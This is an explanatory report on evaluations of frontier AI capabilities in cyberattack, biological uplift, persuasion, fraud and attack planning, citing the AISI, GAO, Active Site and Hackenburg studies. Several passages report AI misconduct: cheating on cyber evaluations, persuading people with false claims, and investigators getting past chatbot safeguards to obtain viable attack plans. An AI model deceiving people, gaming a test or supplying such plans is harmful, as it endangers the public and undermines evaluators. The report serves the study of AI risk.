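The models went beyond known attacks. When a protected service blocked them, they formed and tested hypotheses about how it worked and built or repaired tools, drawing on knowledge of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography. AISI had not seen such behaviour on its earlier ranges. It said the results support OpenAI's view that both models belong at OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyber capability.

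AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that progress during 2026 was faster than AISI forecast, even though AISI kept revising its forecasts upward. A test that takes several months to build may therefore be too easy for models by the time it is ready.

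### How far the Zero Energy result reaches

AISI intended the models to begin outside the protected part of the network, but a misconfigured router let them reach internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI describing this starting position as "assumed compromise", meaning that the attacker is already inside. The results therefore show what the models could do after entry, but not whether they could have got in. AISI plans to test both starting positions separately in the next version.

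The fault probably doesn't explain the whole result. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed every time. The models also had to get past the protections inside the network with no login details. Real networks contain configuration mistakes too, so an attacker may sometimes have a similar advantage.

Other conditions made the task easier. AISI switched off some Windows protections because they did not work well on the range's simulated computers. One of these protections guards login secrets, which may have mattered because the models' goal was to obtain a login secret. The computers' software dated from before September 2026, so it lacked the latest security updates, which might have closed some of the routes the models used.

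The simulated company was also unusual. It was small and ran everything on its own premises, while most organisations rely on cloud services. It had no real employees who might click on a harmful link, and no forgotten old systems, which often give attackers an easy way in. These differences could make a real company harder or easier to attack. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, the network may be more secure than many that businesses use.

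The test could also understate the models' ability. AISI says that a better agent program, a larger budget or a person guiding the model could improve the results. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI wants readers to treat the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". AISI did not measure uplift, which is how much a human attacker would gain from the models' help. It ran both models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results don't show what a customer could do with the public versions.

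Cheating is another possible source of error. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. For Zero Energy, it kept the internet off so the models couldn't look up help, and separately monitored their actions to keep them within the limits of the test. A model also needed the correct credential to pass, so claiming to have finished was not enough.

SpecterOps, which helped build the range, has worked for OpenAI, which developed the models that solved it. *Introducing GhostWorks* (SpecterOps, 2026) describes this work, which involves continuous adversarial testing. Nothing suggests that this gave the models an advantage, and the NCSC separately reviewed the range's design. AISI expects to test other developers' models on the range, which would show whether only OpenAI's can solve it.

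Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, while AISI found that it could take over a hardened network. The two evaluators probably meant different levels of protection by "hardened". An attacker on a network can look for a weakness in any of its machines or in the way they connect, while a single well-protected product may offer far fewer openings. AISI had also left some protections off.

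The largest gap in the evidence is how well models fare against human defenders. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no security staff or AI system investigated alarms or responded to the attack. In a real company, staff might notice unusual activity during a 15-hour intrusion and disconnect the affected machines. The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, therefore warned that the results are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

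Irregular's shorter exercises offer some evidence that models have improved less at avoiding detection than at breaking in. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the average success rate rose from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, and from 94% to 100% on simulated network attacks. The rate on evasion barely changed, from 51% to 52%. That is still high enough to worry a defender, especially if an attacker can target many companies and needs to go unnoticed in only a few.

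## Can models help people make biological or chemical weapons?

Language models now answer questions about laboratory virology better than most virologists do, but it is much less clear whether they help untrained people do laboratory work. In the largest trial so far, beginners with models from mid-2025 completed the core work no more often than beginners with only the internet. But so few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed a doubling of the completion rate.

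Evaluators can't test this harm as directly as they can test cyberattacks. A model can safely carry out a whole cyberattack on a cyber range. But making parts of a biological weapon to see whether a model helps would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Evaluators therefore use written questions, written plans and laboratory work with harmless materials.

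### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio introduced the Virology Capabilities Test in spring 2025. Its 322 questions are about troubleshooting, or working out why an experiment failed and how to fix it. Much of the knowledge this requires is tacit, and virologists learn it by practice. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a model that was given part of the test, states that virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions and left out explicitly hazardous material. A high score is evidence that a model has knowledge a weapon-maker would need, but it doesn't show that anyone could make a weapon using the model.

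The scoring is strict. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, describe a format in which each question has 4 to 10 statements and the model has to pick out all the true ones. If a model judges each statement correctly with probability q, independently of the others, its chance of getting a question with n statements right is:

P(question right) = q^n

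With five statements per question, someone who judges 74% of statements correctly scores about 22%. At 85% the score rises to 44%, and at 90% to 59%. Fairly small differences in knowledge can therefore produce large differences in score, and someone with a low score may still know a good deal.

Virologists answering test questions in their own fields averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8%, according to Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists. By spring 2026, the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, about as well as teams of the top human virologists.

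The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models and colleagues. They might have done better with more time or a colleague's help. Still, SecureBio's researchers had designed the test to probe hands-on knowledge, and o3's result shocked them. One of them, Jasper Götting, told Transformer that people may call this knowledge tacit only because, unlike a language model, they can't hold so many scattered facts in their heads without years of experience to connect them.

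The test doesn't separate the leading models well. With 322 questions, a score near 58% has a margin of error of about 5 points either way. Some developers use only the questions without images, which widens the margin. The *Beam Model Technical Report* refers to a 279-question version in which 172 questions need images. The remaining 107 give a margin of about 9 points.

### Saturated tests and recent system cards

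Transformer reports that leading models were already getting near-perfect scores in 2023 on two common older multiple-choice tests, one about laboratory protocols and one about hazardous knowledge. Models still have room to improve on other tests, such as OpenAI's test of correcting published protocols.

The best models still get about four in ten questions wrong on the Virology Capabilities Test, so it isn't saturated in this sense, but it has lost much of its value as a warning. Evaluators wanted to know whether models could match experts at troubleshooting. Models passed that point in 2025, so a rise in score from 55% to 61% adds little.

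Developers have become more worried in their reports, though they still describe weaknesses in the models. In December 2025, OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. Two months later, in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, models could meet either of two requirements in a DNA design task, but none could reliably meet both at once. Anthropic said it was not sure how uplift in an evaluation carries over to the real world. Beam's November 2026 report placed it among the highest-performing models on the virology test.

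Models can also use tools, and a tool can sometimes replace a skill. Chan and colleagues describe ABC-Bench, a set of agent tasks on which every model tested beat the median human expert at designing DNA fragments and at programming laboratory robots. In three laboratory checks, a robot correctly assembled DNA using programs written by a small OpenAI model.

### What an uplift trial measures

Uplift trials measure how much a model helps people by comparing a group that has a model with a control group that has only the internet. The scores above don't measure this.

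Evaluators randomly assign participants to work with or without the model, so that skill, patience and prior knowledge are spread evenly between the two groups on average. If participants could choose, the most confident might all pick the model and do well for reasons other than its help. Chance can still produce some imbalance, which shrinks as the groups grow.

Statistical power is the probability that a trial detects an effect of a given size if that effect is real. It depends on the number of participants, the size of the effect and how many people succeed without help. For two groups with success rates p₁ and p₀ and sizes n₁ and n₀, the standard error of the difference is approximately:

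SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀]

The 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed difference. A trial whose interval includes both zero and a large gain hasn't shown that the model is harmless.

### The planning studies of 2023 and 2024

Early studies dealt with information and plans rather than laboratory work, and used models that are long out of date. Chan and colleagues trace the question to a 2023 classroom exercise at MIT, in which chatbots took less than an hour to suggest candidate pandemic pathogens and ways to acquire them. The exercise raised alarm, but it couldn't show how much the students would have found with a search engine.

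Two studies in 2024 compared how people performed with and without a language model. RAND had teams play attackers and write plans, and found no statistically significant difference in viability between plans written with a model and those written without one. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 participants and found at most a mild gain in accuracy on tasks related to making a biological threat, which was also not statistically significant.

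Both results reassured people at the time, but they don't rule out that the models helped. A non-significant result in a sample this small is compatible with a moderate gain. RAND's judges also had to estimate whether a plan would work by reading it, as did the judges in the later trial by Gupta and colleagues.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues, from Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, published a much stronger result in February 2026. They gave novices biology problems from eight test sets, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Some participants could use several leading models from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The others had the internet with AI features switched off.

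The researchers report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. These are odds ratios, not ratios of success rates. The odds of success are p/(1 − p), where p is the success rate. A success rate of 5% gives odds of 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of about 0.219, which corresponds to a success rate of 18% and matches the reported rise from approximately 5% to over 17%. Accuracy therefore rose by about 13 percentage points and became about 3.6 times as high, which is still a large gain.

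The Virology Capabilities Test allows a comparison between the novices, the experts and the models alone.

| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| Novices with the internet only | 5.1% |
| Virologists, without language models | about 22% |
| Novices with models from 2025 | 27.7% |
| o3 alone | 43.8% |
| Latest models alone, spring 2026 | 55–61% |

Novices with models did slightly better than the virologists, but they scored 16 points below o3 alone, even though o3 was one of the models they could use. People using models also did worse than a model alone on most of the tests where the researchers could compare the two. Over 80% of the participants with models tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Novices lose some of the benefit of using a model if they reject a correct answer because it looks odd, or choose the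 wrong one of two answers.

Participants were also overconfident in their answers. When they said they were 100% confident, those with models averaged about 45% accuracy and the control group about 35%. Overconfidence matters in laboratory work because an error can waste several days of work before anyone notices it.

The models gave no advantage on one of the eight test sets, a long virology design problem. Participants with models averaged 53.4%, and those without averaged 58.2%. Everyone had received the key scientific paper, which left less for a model to find. Some models also refused to help, and the researchers had accidentally left a required section out of the instructions.

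The study has other weaknesses. Only ten people, from fields such as English and philosophy, did the written and multiple-choice tests. They alternated between working with and without models in a fixed pattern rather than a random one. Another 47 people, with programming experience, did the coding tasks. Asking many questions makes the estimates for these people more precise, but it can't show how much novices in general would differ.

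Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the participants with models gave no indication of difficulty getting past safeguards, and conclude that the safeguards hardly reduced misuse. This evidence doesn't support such a strong conclusion. The virology test, at least, leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so its questions may not have triggered the safeguards that a request for a weapon would.

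### Novices in a laboratory

A person in a laboratory has to handle equipment, keep samples free of contamination and notice when something looks wrong. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Employees with no laboratory experience attempted a routine exercise with a common bacterium, using either a reasoning model or only the internet. Early in the work, the researchers tried a model that could process video, but it repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. The pilot helped show how people use a model in a laboratory, but it had at most ten participants, too few to measure uplift precisely.

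*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the first large trial. Most of the researchers were from the non-profit Active Site. Between June and August 2025, 153 people worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. The researchers set the goals and taught laboratory safety, but participants had to work out the methods and choose the supplies themselves.

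An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet only. Everyone had already taken a four-hour course in using language models. The model group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced each one. Before the work began, the researchers registered their main measure, completion of three core tasks.

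Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three, as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant when the researchers counted everyone.

The clearest sign of help came in cell culture, the work of keeping cells alive and growing. In the model group, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, and they finished about six days earlier on average. Among those who attended regularly, the difference in success was larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. But excluding people who dropped out can undo the balance that random assignment created. The researchers also tested each task separately without correcting for the number of tests, which makes a chance finding more likely.

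People with models tended to get further even when they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 stages, and for 21 of the stages, the completion rate was higher among people with models. These results aren't independent, because anyone who reaches a late stage has usually passed the earlier ones. They still suggest that the models helped people get started, which matters if a real attacker has more than eight weeks.

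### What the trial can and cannot exclude

The observed uplift on the main measure was −1.4 percentage points. The standard error calculated from the two success rates is about 3.8 points, which gives an approximate 95% interval from −8.8 to 6.1. This approximation is unreliable when so few people succeed. Hong and colleagues used a better method and got an interval from −9.9 to 6.9.

At the upper end of the range, the model would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.5%, slightly more than double. At the lower end, it would have considerably reduced participants' chances of success. The internet-only group's small lead means very little, because one more success in the model group would have made the two rates almost identical.

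The researchers also calculated that people with models were 0.79 times as likely to complete the core tasks as people without them, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This interval allows a larger relative gain than the interval for the difference in success rates seems to, because the control group's true success rate is also uncertain. If that rate were 4%, for example, multiplying it by 2.6 would add only about 6.4 percentage points, which fits within both intervals.

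The trial does rule out an effect as large as the one it was designed to detect. The researchers had expected the success rate to rise by 21.6 points, from 18.8% to 40.4%. Experts and skilled forecasters, surveyed separately, had predicted a rise of 15 points, from 12% to 27%. Both gains lie far outside the interval. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* therefore says the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect".

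The work was much harder than the researchers had expected, which reduced the trial's statistical power. At the control group's actual success rate of 6.6%, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (a rise to about 12.3%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (a rise to about 17.4%). To have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate itself, researchers would need about 350 people in each group.

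Whether the trial was large enough therefore depends on how much uplift is worrying. Vaccaro and colleagues gave a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect of concern. The trial would almost certainly have detected a rise from 6.6% to 33%, and its interval excludes a rise that large. But the result offers little reassurance to someone who worries about a doubling of the number of people able to make a virus.

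Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that access to language models makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Under the statistical model's assumptions, there was an 85.5% chance that the effect was positive. This analysis uses more of the evidence than the main result does, but it deserves less weight because they chose it after seeing the data.

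The same statistical model gave only a 1.32-fold gain for completing all three tasks in sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying a 1.4-fold gain across the three tasks would give nearly threefold, but the 1.4 is a prediction for a typical new task and doesn't apply equally to each of the three. People who are good at one task tend to be good at the others, so their chances of success on each can't be multiplied.

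### Why did the novices gain so little?

One explanation is that the obstacle was hands-on skill, which people learn better by watching and practising than by reading. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. An accurate text description of healthy cells may still leave a beginner unsure whether the cells under the microscope are healthy.

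Another explanation is that the models' advice was wrong. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) report that SecureBio and RAND analyzed the trial's transcripts and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. Hong and colleagues had already seen signs of this in the DNA assembly task, where the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong suppliers. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the control group, but requested the right materials at about the same rate.

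The differences between tasks support the second explanation. Cell culture relies heavily on touch and observation, so the models should have helped least there if hands-on skill had been the only obstacle, but it was the task with the clearest gain. DNA assembly depends more on choosing the correct sequences and materials, which a language model could help with in writing, yet the model group did slightly worse at it than the control group.

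This comparison isn't decisive. The tasks differed in difficulty and started at different times, and participants chose which to attempt. Hands-on skill could also have prevented people from succeeding even when the advice was right. The two explanations can be combined in a simple formula, if we assume that wrong advice always leads to failure:

P(success) = P(advice is right) × P(carries it out, given right advice)

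Suppose a model's advice is right 40% of the time and a novice can carry out correct advice 20% of the time, so the novice succeeds 8% of the time. If a better model is right 90% of the time, success rises to 18%. But if the novice can carry out correct advice only 2% of the time, the same improvement raises success from 0.8% to 1.8%. Better advice multiplies the chance of success by the same factor in both cases, but the absolute gain depends on how often the novice can carry out correct advice.

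A third possibility is that people didn't use the models well. About 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. However, people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, though this is only weak evidence against the explanation because people who are stuck may ask more questions. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has studied Cold War weapons programmes, told Hindustan Times that people who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad. The overconfidence that Zhang and colleagues measured fits her point.

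Some biologists think hands-on skill has always been a weaker barrier than people assume. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for SecureBio, that the simplest path to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. They draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. The trial partly supports their view, since more than half of the control group succeeded at cell culture without a teacher. But about 94% of all participants failed to complete the three core tasks in eight weeks, even though they were given a laboratory, equipment and materials, which an attacker working alone would have to obtain.

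Automation might also eventually lower the barrier. Chan and colleagues describe a system that combines AI agents with a two-armed robot and can grow cells about as well as people do by hand. If robots did more of the work, success would depend less on a person's manual skill and more on whether the advice they received was correct. However, according to Transformer, much laboratory work remains too complex to automate fully.

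### Newer models and more experienced users

If wrong advice held the novices back, they should do better with newer models. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice than those from mid-2025. In one example, an older model recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong assembly method, and a newer model got both right. Joe Torres, a senior author of the Active Site trial, told Hindustan Times that newer models seem less likely to invent plausible but wrong sequences.

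More accurate advice is a reason to expect more uplift, but not a measurement of it. No published randomised laboratory trial appears to have tested models released in 2026. In spring 2026, Active Site was planning a follow-up for later that year. Trials like these tend to lag behind new models. Active Site took about six months to publish its results, and four new leading models with better biological abilities came out in that time.

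No one has published a laboratory trial with experienced biologists, who may gain more than novices because they can ask precise questions and notice some of the models' errors. In Anthropic's written tests, biologists with doctorates who used its models worked much faster and wrote better plans for complex virology experiments than those who had only the internet. Yet every plan contained critical errors that would have made it fail. The models also tended to encourage unworkable ideas instead of advising people to drop them.

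How much a person gains depends on what they can already do. Chan and colleagues suggest that a lone beginner gains mainly information and then gets stuck on the physical work, while a specialist gains speed and help with troubleshooting. A state programme might gain proportionally less because it already has experts, but a modest improvement there could matter more in absolute terms. The novice trials can't show whether any of this is correct.

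Other parts of the work have no public test. According to Hindustan Times, published experiments haven't shown whether AI can help someone make a disease-causing virus or bacterium, which may behave differently from the harmless virus in the trial, or keep up production at scale. Researchers have good reasons not to run such experiments. For example, a team at Microsoft designed modified versions of dangerous DNA sequences on a computer but didn't make any of them, after a warning that doing so might look like developing weapons.

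Even if a trial found large uplift, that wouldn't imply an equally large increase in risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to suppose that a future repeat found a fivefold uplift. They associated that result with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their forecasts are judgements rather than measurements, but they show that the forecasters expected other obstacles to remain.

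The British government set up an AI Biosecurity Lab in autumn 2026, partly to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, it will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. That could pay for much larger trials than Active Site's. But if the lab tests OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, it will be judging the products of companies that provide up to two-thirds of its money.

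### Chemical weapons

Much less evidence exists about chemistry. FUSE and the attack-planning trial by Gupta and colleagues both cover it, but neither involves laboratory work. No one appears to have published a chemical counterpart to the Active Site trial, in which novices worked at a bench.

Chan and colleagues recount how researchers took a generative model built for drug discovery, not a language model, and used it to search for toxic molecules. Within hours it had listed tens of thousands of candidates, including known toxic agents. To produce a weapon, someone would still have to make a substance and confirm its effects. The result shows that a tool for finding medicines can also find poisons, but it doesn't measure how much the tool would help someone make a weapon.

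In legitimate research, two systems called ChemCrow and Coscientist used GPT-4 to plan chemical reactions and carry them out with robots. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so current models could presumably do more. But the researchers had built the systems and supplied the equipment, so the results show that a model can direct chemistry in a well-equipped laboratory, not that it can help a beginner in a poorly equipped one.

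Making a chemical may not be the hardest part of an attack either. In 1995 the Aum Shinrikyo cult produced a nerve agent and released it on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people. Transformer reports that the group had planned a deadlier attack but hadn't worked out how to do it. Most tests of biological risk focus on designing and producing an agent, and Götting says that researchers understand the operational side less well. A chemical trial limited to laboratory work would not test the stage at which the cult fell short.

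## How good are models at persuasion, fraud and planning attacks?

Persuasion, fraud and attack planning are harder to score than a break-in on a cyber range, where a program can check whether the model found a hidden flag. For the other three, evaluators have to watch what people do or ask experts for an opinion, and both kinds of evidence are easier to misread.

The evidence is strongest for persuasion. In text conversations, leading models change people's minds more than champion debaters do. Studies of fraud are mostly small or rely on what people say they would do. In a US government test, four chatbots all supplied information that could help someone carry out an attack, but the test didn't measure how often this would happen or how much more the chatbots would help than an internet search.

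### Scoring without a flag

Suppose volunteers' average agreement with a policy rises from 40 to 52 on a 100-point scale after they talk to a model. Some of the rise may have nothing to do with the model's arguments, because people answer differently when asked twice and may guess what the researchers hope to see. Evaluators therefore give other volunteers a conversation on a neutral topic and compare the two groups:

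persuasive effect = average agreement after persuasion − average agreement after a neutral conversation

If the neutral group also started at 40 and ended at 43, the effect is 9 points, not 12.

How people act on a model's message is better evidence of its effect than their answers on a rating scale. But evaluators can't trick people out of their savings to test a scam, and people who know they are in a phishing study may read their email more carefully than usual. So researchers settle for measuring whether people hand over small sums, click harmless links or say they intend to act.

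Evaluators can't carry out an attack plan to see whether it works, so they ask experts to judge it, and experts make mistakes. Suppose an expert approves 90% of workable plans and 30% of unworkable ones. If half of all plans are workable, an approved plan has a 75% chance of working. If only 20% are workable, the chance falls to 43%. In practice, the experts' error rates are unknown because nobody tests the plans.

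### Models against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) describe four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. AISI funded the study, and most of the researchers work there or at the University of Oxford.

Three of the experiments measured attitudes. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy, had a text conversation with a model or a person, and rated their agreement again. A program assigned the partners at random, and the researchers didn't tell participants which kind they had. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers told the models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to persuade by providing information.

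Most of the human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten positions and spent an average of eight paid hours on research. The table shows how many points each group moved participants on the 100-point scale.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect | Models' lead |
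|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The model's lead over the coached debaters was measured within a single experiment. Measured the same way, the debaters had trailed by 6.0 points before coaching. The coaching tool let them practise against the model and see what it would have written in their place. The debaters themselves improved by only about one point, which could be due to chance.

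Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

### Volume and accuracy

The models' messages averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held some models to human length and speed, their estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

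Slowing the models also cut their checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The number of claims strongly predicted persuasive effect across the groups and models in the first two experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the models' advantage probably comes from the volume of information they provide. The restriction changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so it doesn't show which mattered most.

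Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants whose partners made more false claims were hardly more likely to think they had been lied to. This is the study's most worrying result for disinformation, because it suggests that a dishonest persuader would lose little by making things up. The models varied widely in accuracy, and some were more accurate than the human persuaders.

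### Real donations

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Another group talked to a model about a neutral topic. The analysis covered 2,888 people.

The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the neutral group, and the model increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. This ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could have been from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The 14.7 pence difference between the model and the canvassers is more certain, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1 pence. People who talked to the model were more likely to donate, and those who donated gave more.

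The experiment may have put the canvassers at a disadvantage, because they had to type every message without copying and pasting and could not use their voice or appearance. The result applies to fundraising by text and may not hold in person.

### How long the effects last

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. In the attitude experiments, 2,782 people answered, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The models still led by 1.5 points. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the model nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

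How much this decay matters depends on the threat model. A campaign that changes opinions ten months before an election would lose most of its effect by polling day unless it kept talking to people, but a scammer only needs the victim to stay persuaded until they send the money.

### From charity to fraud

These experiments measure a skill also used in harmful persuasion, but the tasks were harmless. Participants discussed ordinary policy questions or gave to a well-known charity from money the researchers had just given them. A fraudster has to persuade people to act against their own interests, usually with their own money, and those people may be much more guarded.

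The participants had also agreed to a conversation with a stranger. Outside a paid study, few people would read long messages from an unknown sender for 14 minutes, and platforms may block the sender first. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which models' effects on attitudes did not predict their effects on behaviour. A model's ability to win a policy argument is therefore weak evidence of how many people it could defraud.

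### Phishing emails

Phishing studies test something closer to fraud, but many measure people's opinions of the emails. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked working adults to evaluate simulated phishing emails written by a model. The emails had four levels of personal detail, from the recipient's workplace alone to their colleagues and shared projects. Across 1,436 evaluations, each additional level raised by 28% the odds that someone said they would click.

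Three such increases multiply the odds by 1.28³, or about 2.1. If 20% of people would click on the least personal email, for example, about 34% would click on the most personal one. With more personal detail, participants who wouldn't click were also less likely to say they would report the email and more likely to say they would delete it, which would leave a company's security team unaware of the attack. But the participants knew the emails were simulated, and they might behave differently with a full inbox at work.

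*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compares emails written by a language model with phishing emails from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. People found the model's emails more realistic and less suspicious. This may be because the emails drew on the targets' public social media posts, not because they were better written. The people who rated the model's emails also scored slightly lower on a test of phishing knowledge than those who rated the other emails (0.51 against 0.58).

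*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) tested AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers in California, who had agreed to take part in a study about email. Each volunteer received between one and three of the emails. Some clicked the link, which led to a page explaining the experiment. This shows that such emails can deceive people, but comparing them with human-written emails would require many more participants. If 10% of people clicked on a criminal's email and 15% on a model's, researchers would need about 680 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

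### A week-long romance scam

In romance-baiting, a scammer builds an emotional relationship with a victim online and then exploits it. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes how these scams depend on trafficked or coerced workers, each managing dozens of conversations at once. With a model that could do this work, scammers would need fewer workers.

In one study, 22 participants talked to two partners for seven days. They were told that both were people, but one was a language model. Participants trusted the model more, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% who complied with the human operator's.

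Those rates correspond to about ten people complying with the model and four with the human, so the sample is very small. Since everyone talked to both partners, the comparison depends on the participants who complied with only one of them. If six complied only with the model and none only with the human, chance would produce a split that uneven about 3% of the time. If the numbers were eight and two, the figure would be about 11%. The difference in trust was statistically clearer. The human operators may also have had less practice than professional scammers.

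### Cost

A model can increase fraud without being more persuasive than a person, because it can lower the cost of approaching each target. Fraud makes money when the share of targets who fall for it is greater than that cost divided by the average amount taken from each victim. If an approach costs $2 and a victim loses $1,000, the fraudster breaks even with one victim in every 500 targets. If the cost falls by 95%, to 10 cents, the fraudster breaks even with one in 10,000.

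That reduction is plausible. *Malicious Use of Generative AI*, a briefing from the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, cites an academic study that estimated generative AI could cut the cost of phishing by more than 95%. Some of the savings may come from tasks other than writing. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), a review of the evidence, also lists finding and profiling targets, copying websites and automating the delivery of attacks.

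### The GAO test of attack planning

GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, released on 18 November 2026, describes how investigators secretly tried to get four widely used chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, to help plan attacks that spring. They randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and the other two to an attack on the electricity grid meant to cause economic harm. GAO did not reveal which chatbot produced which result.

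Each chatbot's safeguards responded, for example by refusing requests, but the investigators got past them every time and had usable information from each chatbot in less than 12 hours. GAO then checked the information through research, site visits and interviews with outside experts, including a bomb squad commander, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

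GAO called the plans largely viable, though IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that they contained some errors, including inaccurate maps. The investigators changed some of their checks for safety reasons and didn't test every instruction. They were judging whether the information could help someone plan an attack, not whether the attack would succeed.

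The investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience to write the plans, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. The result therefore measures what skilled people and a model did together, as in CSET's 2021 study of GPT-3 and disinformation. A less skilled person might have got less from the same chatbot.

### What one run can show

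GAO ran the test once with each chatbot. A single success proves that a chatbot can supply such information and that its safeguards can fail.

But one success is very little evidence of how often an attempt would succeed. By the method used earlier for runs that all fail, one success in one run is consistent with any success rate above 5%. Four successes in four runs would put the rate above about 47% if all four chatbots had the same rate in both scenarios, but there is no reason to assume that they did. GAO agreed that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that the results could not be used to compare the chatbots.

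The success rate for a whole session also differs from the rate for a single request. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, GAO's Kevin Walsh said that one company had examined more than 300 of the investigators' requests. About a third of the responses were harmless answers, a third were refusals and the rest steered the conversation towards something safer, but the investigators still got what they wanted.

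### The missing baseline and the companies' replies

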